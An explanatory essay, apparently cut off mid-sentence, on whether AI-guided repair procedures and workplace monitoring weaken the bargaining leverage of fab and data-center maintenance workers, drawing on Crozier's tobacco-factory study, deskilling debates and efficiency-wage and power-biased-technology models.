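# Whether AI guidance and workplace monitoring weaken maintenance workers' leverage before robots replace them

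## What leverage maintainers have and where it comes from

Maintainers are the technicians and engineers who keep chip plants, data centers, and their power and cooling systems running. Anyone who governs or earns money through computers depends on maintainers, because machines wear out. This dependence gives maintainers leverage, at least in principle, meaning they can win concessions by withholding their work or credibly threatening to.

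People disagree about how long that leverage will last. Some argue that it will fade well before robots can do the repairs. They say an AI system that watches a job through a camera and tells a novice what to do next would make each experienced worker replaceable, and continuous automated monitoring of the workforce would stop joint action before it began. Others answer that instructions cannot capture some kinds of expertise, or that automating most of a plant makes the few remaining human jobs more critical. Both sides assume that maintainers have some power now. The sources of that power predate AI, and a sociologist identified many of them by studying cigarette factories.

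### The work that still needs hands

A fab, the usual name for a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, runs with few hands on the product itself. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines in sealed pods, and scheduling software picks the route. 이 (2026), in the Korean newspaper report *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, describes core steps such as wafer transport as largely automatic, while equipment servicing, parts supply and facility upkeep still take people. (Samsung plans to send robots into that remaining work from 2028.)

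A machine that etches patterns into wafers inside a vacuum chamber needs maintenance because residue builds up on the chamber walls and parts wear away. For scheduled maintenance, a technician takes the machine out of production, lets air into the chamber, opens it, cleans it or swaps the worn parts, closes it, pumps the air out and checks for leaks. The machine then runs test wafers and returns to production only if they come out clean. In an unscheduled stop, the technician first has to find the fault, and the same symptom may come from a seal, a valve or a gas line.

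Other crews maintain the building's systems, which supply ultrapure water, process gases, clean-room air and electricity, and treat exhaust. A fab usually has several etching machines of the same type, so it loses only a fraction of its output when one breaks, whereas a loss of power or water can halt all production. Keeping power and water running is therefore a bottleneck task, meaning one whose failure stops or spoils whatever depends on it.

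Data centers divide the labor similarly. Software moves computing jobs off a failed server, reroutes traffic and restarts machines remotely. A person still replaces the dead drive, processor or damaged cable, repairs a leaking coolant line, changes the batteries in the backup supply and tests the generators. Because operators build in spare capacity, most single failures do little immediate harm. If maintainers stopped work, many sites would probably degrade over weeks before they went offline.

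### Crozier's cigarette factories

The best-known study of maintenance workers' power comes from the French state tobacco monopoly, the maker of Gauloises and Gitanes. The sociologist Michel Crozier interviewed workers and managers in three of its plants for a book of 1963, which appeared in Portuguese as *O Fenômeno Burocrático*. A quicker survey of two thirds of the monopoly's plants turned up smaller differences than he had expected, according to *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case on the study. (The teaching case counts thirty plants in all. Kuty (1997), in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*, a detailed retelling, counts fourteen.)

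The plants had no more than 400 employees each. A workshop held between 60 and 130 production workers, most of them women, and about a dozen maintenance workers, all men. Each maintenance worker usually had sole responsibility for adjusting, servicing and repairing three machines. He reported to the plant's technical engineer, not to the workshop chief. He had got the job by passing a difficult trade examination, and production workers could not be promoted into it.

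Nearly everything else followed written rules. Headquarters in Paris set the output norms and the pay. Seniority decided who worked where. A vacant post went to the longest-serving volunteer, and if nobody volunteered, the newest worker had to move. The workshop chief called the roll and kept the accounts. Even the director could not choose, dismiss or promote his staff, so he had few ways to reward or punish them.

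The machines broke down often, and uneven raw material made them hard to keep in adjustment. The rules partly governed these stoppages, though accounts of the case tend to treat them as the one event the rules did not cover. Only the maintenance worker could make the repair, and the rules also set what happened to the idle crew. After a stoppage of less than an hour and a half, according to the teaching case, the crew had to make up the lost output by working harder. After a longer one, they went to a side workshop for duller, worse-paid tasks or moved to other machines by seniority. But headquarters never managed to regulate the repairer's discretion, as Kuty stresses. The operators lost pay if output fell too far below the norm, whatever the cause, so it mattered to them whether he came at once or took his time.

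The maintenance workers' monopoly on repairs rested both on their skill and on regulations that protected their discretion while removing everyone else's. Kuty notes that some workshop chiefs might have been just as able to fix the machines, but the maintenance workers cited the regulations to fight off any attempt.

In Kuty's account, the maintenance workers, who gained from the lack of written instructions, had hidden the machine drawings and passed their tricks of the trade to one another on the job. Part of their knowledge had therefore once been on paper. The case is good evidence of hoarded knowledge but weaker evidence of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that its holder uses but cannot fully put into words. The difference could be large for AI guidance, since a camera can presumably record what a worker hides more easily than it can capture what he is unable to explain.

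Crozier's team asked 92 production workers, in the shops where stoppages mattered most, whether the mechanics repaired a stopped machine as fast as they could. A third said yes, 55 percent said it depended on the man, and 12 percent said no. One woman said, "We depend on them, they are the ones who give the orders." Yet three quarters of the women in these shops said they got on well with their own mechanic. On the question about repairs, only 5 percent of the operators, who dealt with the mechanic all day, said no, compared with 25 percent of the women who collected the finished product and the men who fed the machines, who never dealt with him. *O Fenômeno Burocrático* attributes this difference to the caution of people who could not risk a quarrel, and points out that the same operators complained more than their colleagues about the technical service in general. This explanation is plausible,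 but with 58 respondents the difference depends on only a few answers.

The hostility between maintenance workers and workshop chiefs was open. About 46 percent of maintenance workers voiced doubts about the chiefs' competence. When interviewers asked the chiefs whether maintenance workers undercut their authority over production, only 17 percent said yes, but more than a third refused to answer.

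The maintenance workers could also act together. In practice they led the union branches, and three quarters of production workers were union members. At the first plant they boycotted Crozier's survey because they felt slighted that the researchers had spent the preparatory weeks on the production workers. Later, seven of them discussed the results as a group. Most had been lukewarm about their trade in private interviews, but in the group they let the most indignant speakers give the official line and seemed to approve, although they knew the researchers had heard otherwise in the interviews.

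The maintenance workers' power had limits. Crozier calls it hidden and illegitimate, and it was hidden well enough that only 2 percent of production workers named maintenance as the job that mattered most to running the factory, while 29 percent named the director. Even with this power, the men had no realistic hope of winning the right they wanted to compete for junior engineering posts, and they worked under a standing expectation that a reorganization would end the arrangement. Crozier's interviews and questionnaires record dependence and resentment, but they don't show how long repairs took or whether anyone prolonged them to win something.

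Other plants may be organized differently. In *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, Bourrier (1996) applied Crozier's method to operations and maintenance staff and found that the two plants used quite different strategies to pursue reliability.

### From one workshop to a theory of power

Crozier's general rule, set out in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the theoretical chapter of the same study, is that some uncertainty remains however many regulations an organization writes, and whoever controls it gains power over the people it affects. The fewer areas of uncertainty remain, the more power each one gives. Experts therefore have the most power where management has regulated everything around them, but only "as long as their own task cannot be rationalized."

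Both sides of the AI dispute can cite that sentence. Maintenance workers lose their power if step-by-step guidance makes repair routine, because the condition is no longer met. But if guidance and robots take over everything except some repairs that are hard to automate, the workers who do those repairs end up in the mechanics' position, with even more power.

Workers can also withhold work without walking out. Crozier describes the *grève du zèle*, in which French public employees slowed or stopped their offices' work by obeying every rule exactly. It worked because no set of rules covers everything, and managers rely on their staff to fill the gaps.

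Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, extended the argument to organizations in general, arguing that the players who control most of the crucial uncertainties get the upper hand. They added that the other side can counterbalance a technical advantage through legal constraints, the distribution of authority and control over information channels. Baripedia's *Sociological criticism of the bureaucratic model*, a set of lecture notes, lists the four sources of power they identified. The first is a skill that is difficult to replace, and the first example given is machine maintenance workers.

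In 1971 David Hickson and four colleagues developed the idea into their strategic contingencies theory of power. They explained a department's power by three conditions: it copes with uncertainty on behalf of others, it is central, and the organization cannot easily get the same work done by someone else. Centrality depends on how many other departments its work connects to, and on how quickly and severely the final output suffers if it stops. In this theory, a department gains power by coping with uncertainty successfully, not from the uncertainty itself. The conditions also work in combination, so a highly skilled repair team would have little power over a firm that could easily replace it. Routine reduces power too, because a task reduced to a procedure is easier to hand to a substitute.

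The theory concerns departments inside a firm and does little to explain whether workers can organize, a gap that labor scholars filled. In 2000, Erik Olin Wright distinguished associational power, which workers get from unions and other collective organizations, from structural power, which they get from their place in the economy. Beverly Silver's 2003 history of labor unrest, *Forces of Labor*, divided structural power into two kinds. Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or having something else to live on. Workplace bargaining power comes from workers' position in a tightly linked production process, where a small group at a key point can halt far more than its own work.

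Workers who are scarce are often also in a position to stop production, but not always. A specialist in one rare machine may be nearly impossible to hire, yet matter little in a fab that has nine other machines like it. The crew that runs the water plant may have ordinary training and still be able to stop the entire site. AI guidance that lets novices do skilled work makes the specialist less scarce. It doesn't change the water crew's position, but that position gives them little leverage if someone else can take over the same day.

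### A way to keep the arguments apart

A simple product helps to keep track of which argument bears on what:

Leverage = p × D × T

Here p is the probability that a joint action begins before someone detects and stops it, D is the value of output lost per day while the work is withheld, and T is the number of days until other people or machines restore the work. The formula gives an expected loss in dollars. It is only a way to compare the arguments here, not a published law, and nobody has fitted it to data.

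For a baseline, suppose an even chance that the action gets under way, a loss of $100 million a day, and 180 days to restore the work. The expected loss is then 0.5 × $100 million × 180, or $9 billion. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real site.

The sociological concepts fit fairly easily into T, D and p. Difficulty of substitution and scarce skill belong to T, centrality and position in production to D, and associational power to p. The tobacco mechanics, with their discipline and union posts, were well placed for the last of these. A slow repair also needs no meeting or announcement, which would have made it hard to stop in advance.

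The product simplifies by treating every lost day as equally costly. In a data center with spare capacity, the loss would more likely start near zero and climb. Suppose it climbs steadily to $100 million a day by day 180. The baseline leverage is then $4.5 billion, and cutting the replacement time from 180 days to 18 reduces it to $45 million, a hundredfold fall for a tenfold cut in T. Quick replacement therefore reduces leverage most where harm builds slowly. In a fab, by contrast, a sudden power failure can ruin wafers in the first minutes, and even a fast replacement crew can't recover them.

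The terms also affect one another. Workers who expect to be replaced within a week are less likely to join in, so a fall in T probably lowers p too. The full 180 days of replacement time count only if the workers can go that long without pay. Even then, the $9 billion is what the other side stands to lose, which may be much more than it would concede.

Each of the four positions in the dispute concerns one term. The replaceability argument is that AI-guided procedures shorten T. The monitoring argument is that surveillance lowers p. Defenders of tacit knowledge hold that T stays long for at least some jobs, whatever the instructions. The bottleneck argument is that automation raises D for the tasks left to people. Because the terms are multiplied together, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. If guidance cut the replacement time (T) from 180 days to 60, the daily loss (D) would have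 to triple, to $300 million, for maintainers to have as much leverage as before. If monitoring also cut the chance of starting (p) from 0.5 to 0.05, the daily loss would have to reach $3 billion.

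## The case that AI-guided procedures make each maintainer replaceable

People who expect maintainers' leverage to fade early start from the order in which AI is likely to automate work. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how quickly robots might come to build more robots, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to take over cognitive work before physical work. Cognitive tasks vary less, at least in key fields such as AI research. They happen entirely on computers and leave behind documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings to learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Davidson and Hadshar also think it would take years to produce millions of humanoid robots even after someone had perfected one, while a newly trained AI system can run as millions of copies at once.

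Until robots can do the physical work, Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage of "AI-directed human labour," in which AI systems plan and diagnose while people do the manual tasks. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system would watch each worker and give specific advice in real time. It would also use the recordings to improve whole factories and to coordinate many people on one project. Because this stage needs no advance in robotics, they think it could in principle spread quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

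Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the gains is rough, and they say they are less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The best workers in a firm produce perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so raising most people to that level might double output. Better-run organizations might triple it, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. People who move into manual work after AI takes over their desk jobs might double it again. Together these multiply to 12, which they give as about 10. Their evidence for the first doubling concerns labourers in general, who earn between $13 and $26 an hour in the US, so it is weak evidence for how much a technician hunting for a leak in a vacuum chamber would gain.

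If AI brings most workers close to the level of the best, an employer has less reason to fear losing the best. This inference goes beyond Davidson and Hadshar, who don't argue that workers lose leverage. No single author seems to make the full argument about maintainers, but Cynthia Estlund, a professor of labor law at New York University, comes close to its central claim. In *Losing Leverage*, Estlund (2023) calls it "fairly self-evident" that workers' market power depends partly on how easily employers can replace them. She is writing about outsourcing and automation, not AI guidance, and she includes maintenance among the functions that big firms have contracted out since the 1970s. She offers the idea that easier replacement has reduced workers' power as a hypothesis, because she says she lacks the tools to test it.

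Estlund also describes a "replacement-threat effect," in which the option to replace workers weakens them even if the employer never uses it. An AI system could therefore weaken maintenance workers if both sides believed it could keep a fab running through a strike. The threat is stronger in the US, where since 1938 the law has let employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay and conditions. Nearly all other advanced industrial democracies forbid this.

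### From recording an expert to replacing one

Suppose a fab wants to be able to service its etching machines without the dozen technicians who know them best. It would start by recording those technicians at work. Each one wears a camera and a microphone and talks through the job, while the machine logs its pressures, gas flows and valve positions. Each recording also shows whether the repair worked, based on whether the chamber passes its leak check and produces clean test wafers.

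Software then turns the recordings into procedures. It matches the video to the machine's logs, divides each repair into steps and records what the technician looked at before choosing the next step. Where two technicians treat the same symptom differently, it compares their results. The product would be a set of branching instructions more than a conventional manual. For example, if the pressure climbs quickly after pumping, the technician should test a certain seal before touching the valve. These instructions could capture the kind of knowledge that Crozier's mechanics hid, though perhaps not their tacit knowledge.

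A novice with the same camera can now follow an AI-guided procedure, in which an AI system watches the work and adapts its step-by-step instructions to it. The system identifies the part in view, indicates which bolt to loosen, and warns the novice who reaches for the wrong one. If a reading is unexpected, the system changes the instructions.

For faults that don't match any recording, the argument relies on remote diagnosis. The camera feed and the machine's logs go to a more capable AI system, or to a human specialist in another city, who works out the likely fault and sends back the next test to run. One specialist could cover many sites. Because the expertise would be off site, a walkout at the plant would take away the workers who do the physical repairs, but the employer could still get faults diagnosed.

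Newcomers would then have less to learn before starting. They'd still need to handle tools, work in a clean room and stay safe around toxic gases and high voltage, but they could skip the years it takes to build up a memory of past faults. The pool of substitutes would expand beyond people who have serviced that model of machine to include people with general mechanical training, such as contractors and technicians from other plants. On Davidson and Hadshar's assumptions, some former desk workers would join them after training.

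The size of that pool matters in a strike. *Capitalist-Worker Conflict and Involuntary Unemployment* (Osborne, 1984) showed this with a simple model. An employer who has hired every available worker has no strike-breakers to bring in, so he bargains from a weak position. In the model, he avoids this by leaving some workers unemployed. AI guidance would give him a reserve more cheaply, by making people outside the trade employable in it.

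The employer has to make the recordings before a dispute, when they look like a training project. A technician who refuses to wear the camera achieves little if his colleagues wear it. The fab may not even need its own staff's cooperation, because etching-machine makers employ service engineers who know the same models from many customers' plants.

But the replacement time can't be shorter than its slowest step. If security checks on newcomers take 60 days, T is at least 60 days, however good the instructions are. A strike also removes the whole crew at once, so a system that easily covers one resignation might fail badly when 200 people walk out. The employer would need enough novices, equipment and remote specialists to cover everyone.

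### Braverman's thesis and its critics

The idea that managers can extract skilled workers' knowledge and hand it back as instructions is much older than AI. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, built his 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* around it. He argued that employers break complex work into narrow steps and reserve the planning for managers, which he called the separation of conception from execution. The result is deskilling, a fall in the skill the job requires. It cuts training and labor costs and takes away the worker's control over how to do the job. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces the debate that followed Braverman's book.

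Braverman's main example was the scientific management of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who timed workers' movements and prescribed the best ones. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, quotes Taylor's 1911 claim that management planned each man's work at least a day ahead and usually gave him complete written instructions.

Nobody can write such instructions the day before an unexpected breakdown, because nobody knows yet what will be wrong. This may help explain why repair workers kept their discretion in the factories Crozier studied. An AI system that revises its instructions after every reading would remove much of this difficulty. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work* makes a broader claim about software that manages and monitors workers: "Taylorism has finally become technically feasible." Bruegel's *The impact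 of artificial intelligence on the nature and quality of jobs* distinguishes AI that automates a worker's tasks from AI that automates management, which affects workers' autonomy and use of skill. An AI-guided procedure would do both, by taking over the diagnosis and directing the person doing the repair.

Critics accused Braverman of romanticizing craft work and treating workers as passive. Andrew Friedman pointed out that managers can choose between direct control, with close supervision and little discretion, and "responsible autonomy," which gives workers some leeway so that the firm benefits from their ability to adapt. In his account, workers' resistance and the limits of coercion pushed managers toward autonomy. When a machine breaks down overnight, a manager may well prefer a technician with judgment to one who waits for instructions.

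Richard Edwards added that large firms control workers through the pace of machinery, formal rules and career ladders. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop and found that workers made a game of beating their piece-rate quotas. They enjoyed the game, and they cooperated with management by playing it.

These objections seriously weaken Braverman's account of how managers run a workplace in normal times. They weaken the replaceability argument less, because it only requires that managers be able to use the recorded procedures when they need to. An employer could leave technicians their autonomy all year and keep the procedures for a strike. Burawoy's finding may support the argument, because technicians who take pride in a fast repair might be happy to have a system record it. The objection about passivity is harder to dismiss. Maintainers can guess what the recordings are for, and while replacing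 them still takes 180 days, they are well placed to refuse as a group or to demand a lot in return for their consent.

### What happens to the value of skill

Danieli (2024), in *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, assumes that machines replace skill and leave the worker in place, whereas many economic models of automation assume that they replace workers. A calculator, for instance, lets someone who is bad at arithmetic do sums as well as someone who is good at it.

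In Danieli's model, a worker's output φ depends on skill θ and technology τ, and better technology raises everyone's output. Its effect on the skilled depends on this quantity:

ε = ∂² log φ / ∂θ ∂τ

Better technology widens the proportional gap in output between more and less skilled workers in the same occupation if ε is positive, and narrows it if ε is negative, in which case their pay converges too. Suppose an expert clears a fault in two hours and a novice takes eight. With guidance, the expert takes 1.5 hours and the novice takes two hours. Both are faster, but the expert goes from being four times as productive as the novice to only a third more productive.

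Danieli tested the model with a survey that followed American households from 1980 to 2017. In routine occupations, the return to skill fell sharply from the late 1980s and kept falling for more than two decades. The average skill of workers in those occupations also fell, and by 2015 it was below the average in manual occupations. This is reasonable evidence that technology can devalue skill without eliminating the worker. But it comes from an earlier generation of technology and from routine work, which doesn't include finding an unfamiliar fault.

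Most jobs mix expert tasks with simple ones, and *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that the effect of automation depends on which it removes. The paper assumes that a worker must be able to do every task left in the job, and that anyone who can do the expert tasks can also do the simple ones. If automation removes the expert tasks, people with less expertise qualify, so employment rises and pay falls relative to other occupations. If it removes the simple tasks, fewer people qualify for the remaining work, so employment falls and relative pay rises.

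Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

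Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires indirectly, by how rare and field-specific the words in its description were, but this measure does predict pay.

If AI takes over diagnosis and leaves people the manual steps, what happened to inventory clerks will probably happen to maintainers. If it takes over record-keeping, parts orders and routine inspections and leaves them the diagnosis, they will follow the accounting clerks instead. The replaceability argument depends on the first outcome. Productivity could rise in either case. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automating expert tasks makes work more productive but tends to lower wages, because more people qualify for the job.

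Pay can fall even where the remaining work is difficult. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), a position paper on freelancers, describes clients who pay less for correcting AI output than they once paid for original work. Clients treat correction as something almost anyone can do, although catching mistakes in fluent output takes skill. A technician who signs off on an AI system's diagnoses might be paid less for the same reason. He could still keep his leverage if signing off takes expertise, because his employer would discover that soon after he stopped.

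### Bargaining when training takes time

Wages are an imperfect guide to what workers could win by withholding their work. The model in Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel's *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993) is more useful here, because it makes pay depend on the threat to leave. In the model, a firm hires its workers before production starts and can't bring in outsiders until production is over. Stole and Zwiebel justify this on the grounds that training someone takes time. Until production starts, any worker can reopen pay talks, and the firm and the worker split the gain from staying together equally.

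Let f₁ be the output that one worker adds, f₂ the extra output from a second, and w₀ what either could earn elsewhere. The wage with one worker, and then with two, is:

w(1) = ½f₁ + ½w₀

w(2) = ⅓f₂ + ⅙f₁ + ½w₀

Suppose the first technician adds $120 of output an hour, the second adds $60, and either could earn $20 elsewhere. A technician working alone gets $70. Two technicians bargaining separately get $50 each. If one of them left, the firm would lose $60 of output and have to raise the other's pay from $50 to $70. If the two bargained as a single unit, they would produce $140 more than they could earn elsewhere and split that amount evenly with the firm. Each would then get $55.

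If substitutes needed no training, the firm could bring in a competent outsider for $20 at any moment. Losing one technician would then cost it nothing, so neither technician could get more than $20. If the firm could bring in two outsiders, the technicians couldn't get more by bargaining together either. In this model, the technicians' whole premium, whether $30 or $35, comes from the time it takes to train a substitute, which AI guidance is supposed to shorten.

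Most employers are somewhere between these extremes. *A Theory of the Firm with Non-binding Employment Contracts* (Wolinsky, 2000) models a firm that has opportunities to replace its workers, but the workers keep some bargaining power even without a union. Replacing workers takes time and effort, so the option to do so weakens their threat to quit but does not eliminate it.

Stole and Zwiebel also show that a firm in this position will hire more people than it otherwise would, and will sometimes choose a less efficient technology, to reduce what its workers can demand. By the same logic, an employer might pay for AI guidance that made repairs no faster or better, just to have substitutes available.

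Economists later found a mistake in the model, but it doesn't affect this conclusion. Stole and Zwiebel correctly calculated the wages that neither side would want to renegotiate, but they were wrong to think that the sequence of negotiations they described would produce those wages. *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018) proves that this sequence gives more to workers who bargain earlier, and presents another that does produce the original wages. The correction affects how the parties divide the gains, but the firm still has no substitute at hand if talks break down.

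### Autor's opposing reading

David Autor, who helped develop the theory about expert tasks, is more hopeful about AI guidance. In his 2024 essay, he argues that real-time advice and guardrails could let more people do some of the high-stakes work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. He thinks this could improve jobs for people without college degrees and reduce inequality, though he calls his argument "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable." The benefits also depend on foundational training, because a tool that helps a trained person can be dangerous to an untrained one, just as a pneumatic nail gun saves a roofer time but is likely to injure a hobbyist.

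For some maintainers this would amount to a promotion. A technician who now only swaps parts could start diagnosing faults, with an AI system checking the reasoning, and could reasonably ask for more money.

The two readings are mostly about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. Giving technicians access to expert work raises their standing and lowers that of the experts who used to have the work to themselves. Autor accepts this. He writes that expertise earns a premium only while it is scarce, and he welcomes the prospect that AI could weaken doctors' monopoly over medical care. Crozier's mechanics had a similar monopoly over repairs. Autor also considers AI very good at acquiring tacit knowledge, which would make experts easier to replace if he is right.

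His point about foundational training is a bigger problem for the replaceability argument. If guidance works only for people who already know vacuum systems or high-voltage equipment, how quickly an employer can replace a maintainer depends on how many such people are available and not on strike themselves. A fab with several others nearby might find them within days, while a remote data center might wait months.

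Other writers think the outcome depends on who controls the technology. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blame rising inequality and weak wage growth on employers' excess power. Lewis Silkin's *Strike while the AI is hot* (2026) summarizes a report by the British think tank IPPR, which argues that AI could augment, degrade or displace labor depending on who controls its introduction. IPPR wants employers to have a legal duty to consult workers and unions about AI. Maintainers with enough leverage today could go further and demand a contract that bars the employer from using their recordings during a strike. If a court would enforce the contract, replacing them would still take a long time, even after the technology could speed it up.

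### Thirty days instead of 180

In the running example, guidance cuts the replacement time from 180 days to 30. The chance of starting stays at 0.5 and the daily loss at $100 million, so leverage falls from $9 billion to $1.5 billion (0.5 × $100 million × 30) before any robot is installed. If the daily loss instead climbs steadily from zero to $100 million by day 180, leverage falls from $4.5 billion to $125 million.

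The 30 days are an assumption that only trials with real novices can test. The calculation also assumes that the substitutes restore all the lost output. Guided novices might instead restore 80 percent of it on day 30, with the rest waiting for fully trained technicians on day 180. The employer would then lose $100 million a day for 30 days and $20 million a day for another 150, or $6 billion in total. Leverage would be $3 billion, twice the simple estimate, and half of it would come from the 20 percent of output that the novices couldn't restore.

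## The case that monitoring stops organizing and sabotage early

Workplace monitoring is the continuous recording and automated analysis of what workers do, say or access at work. It may cost little extra in a plant that already uses AI guidance, because recording technicians to guide novices also shows the employer who works slowly, who talks to whom and who opens which cabinet. People who expect maintainers to lose their leverage early think a monitored technician working alone could no longer gain much from being hard to supervise. They also think a group would find it harder to act together, because the employer could step in while only a few people were involved.

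### What a worker gains from being hard to watch

Crozier's mechanics could come at once or take their time, since few others could tell how long a repair should take. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, give the standard economic account of what that freedom is worth. In their model, a firm can't watch its workers all the time, and the worst it can do to a worker it catches slacking is fire him. Firing doesn't punish him if he can get an equally good job the same day. Workers therefore slack unless losing the job would leave them worse off, and the firm has to pay them enough that it would.

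Let w be the wage, e the worker's disutility from effort and b̄ his income out of work. The firm catches a slacking worker at rate q, unemployed people find jobs at rate a, workers lose their jobs for other reasons at rate b, and everyone discounts the future at rate r, all per year. J is the lifetime value of having the job, and U is the lifetime value of being unemployed.

A worker who slacks saves e, but he runs a risk q of losing the difference between J and U. He makes the effort only if that risk costs him at least as much as the effort does:

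q(J − U) ≥ e

The job must therefore be worth at least e/q more than unemployment. At the lowest wage that achieves this, a worker who makes the effort gets the wage, minus the effort, minus the risk b of losing e/q:

rJ = w − e − b(e/q)

An unemployed person gets b̄ plus the chance a of gaining e/q:

rU = b̄ + a(e/q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves r(e/q) on the left. Rearranging gives the wage the firm has to pay:

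w ≥ b̄ + e + e(a + b + r)/q

The first two terms only make up for the worker's effort and the income he would have had out of work. The third is his surplus, which he gets because the firm can't see everything. Suppose e is 1 and a + b + r is 0.5. If q is 0.5, the firm takes two years on average to catch a slacking worker, and the surplus is 1. If better monitoring raises q to 2, the average falls to six months and the surplus to 0.25.

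This calculation holds the job-finding rate fixed. In the full model, cheaper labor leads firms to hire more people, so a fired worker finds another job sooner and wages recover slightly. Better monitoring in this model therefore lowers both pay and unemployment.

Shapiro and Stiglitz predict higher wages at firms where slacking does more damage, and broken machinery is one of their examples. Fabs fit that description, so part of a technician's pay may be a premium for care that nobody can check. But the model assumes all workers are identical, so being fired carries no stigma. A technician in a small trade, where employers ask about his last job, already has a reputation to lose, so a smaller premium may be enough to keep him careful. Shapiro and Stiglitz expected their mechanism to matter most in lower-paid, lower-skilled blue-collar work.

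The evidence for the theory is suggestive. *Efficiency Wages* (Acemoglu 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, describes a 1991 comparison of fast-food restaurants. Chain-owned restaurants, where the researcher expected weaker supervision, paid more than franchises. Another study, of a car maker that paid the same wage at all its plants, found fewer disciplinary dismissals where that wage was high by local standards. Both findings fit the theory but could have other causes, and neither study involved repair work.

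Acemoglu also asks his students to consider a firm that fires only a fraction α of the workers it catches slacking and does nothing to the rest. The risk a slacking worker faces is then αq instead of q. If the firm raises q from 0.5 to 2 but fires only a quarter of those it catches, the surplus returns to 1. An employer that needs 180 days to replace a technician may well be this reluctant to fire.

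### Power-biased technological change

Frederick Guy and Peter Skott argue in *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality* (2005) that information technology has changed pay partly by changing which workers employers can monitor. They call this power-biased technological change, in contrast to the more familiar idea that technology favors skilled workers. They give the example of truck drivers. Before the 1980s, employers had only a vague idea of where their drivers were. Satellite tracking later showed them each truck's position and how its engine was running. Driving took as much skill as before, but drivers could no longer take advantage of slack in their schedules, and employers could use the data to remove it.

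Deskilling and loss of power can happen separately. Guy and Skott point out that industrial unions made many deskilled workers powerful, while plenty of skilled cooks and musicians have little power. In their account, an employee's power depends on how much he controls, how well the employer can see what he does, and how well the employer understands the situation he is in. Employers' limited understanding has probably protected maintenance workers most. A camera can show that a technician has stood in front of an open machine for 20 minutes, but a manager who doesn't know what is wrong with the machine can't tell whether the technician is thinking or stalling. An AI system that diagnoses the fault independently and knows how long similar repairs took would give the manager some of that missing knowledge.

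*A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) presents the shorter form of their formal model, which extends the logic of Shapiro and Stiglitz to two groups of workers. The groups differ only in how closely firms can monitor them, and neither can take the other's jobs. Workers choose how hard to work by weighing the effort against the risk of losing the job, and firms set wages with that choice in mind. Better monitoring makes a worker's chance of keeping his job depend more on his own effort.

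Skott and Guy then solve the model numerically, raising the monitoring of one group tenfold and leaving the other's unchanged. The results depend on how easily firms can substitute one group for the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution (a low value means firms need the two groups in nearly fixed proportions). The table gives the results for the group under closer monitoring, with effort and wages in the model's own units.

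| Case | Effort | Wage | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before closer monitoring | 0.45 | 4.45 | 21% |
| After, elasticity 1 | 0.72 | 5.73 | 18% |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.63 | 19% |
| After, elasticity 0.09 | 0.61 | 2.55 | 25% |

People in the monitored group work harder in every case. When substitution is easy, they also earn more and find jobs more easily, because firms get more from each worker and want to hire more. When substitution is hard, firms have little use for the extra effort, so the group's wages fall and its unemployment rises. Guy and Skott regard 0.5 as perhaps the most plausible elasticity of substitution, but they know of no attempt to estimate it for groups that differ in power. At 0.5, the monitored group's wage barely changes, while the other group's rises from 4.45 to 6.73. The model's firmest result is that closely monitored workers work harder and fall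 behind others in pay, but their pay and employment fall outright only under narrower conditions.

Maintainers could be in either group. If a fab closely monitors its technicians but not its engineers, the technicians fall behind. If monitoring mainly affects machine operators, technicians who keep their discretion could end up better paid than before.

Guy and Skott also show that a firm can profit from monitoring even if it makes production less efficient. In a version of their model with one group of workers, a technology that improves monitoring fivefold but is 25 percent less productive raises profits from 1.40 to 1.54 and lowers the wage from 4.91 to 4.12. An employer might therefore keep a monitoring system that slows repairs.

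The model leaves out collective action, as the paper notes, so it can't explain how monitoring affects a strike. The paper cites evidence that fear of losing a job has less effect on effort where unions are strong. The model would therefore have described the tobacco mechanics poorly, because they led their union branches.

### Why a few early movers matter

A strike needs people willing to go first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must join before that person does. At that point, joining seems to do the person more good than harm. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone. Strikes are one of Granovetter's examples. Being one of only a few strikers is dangerous, and he expects people in insecure jobs to have higher thresholds.

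His best-known illustration has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The first person breaks the window as before, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, and the riot ends with one. In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, then

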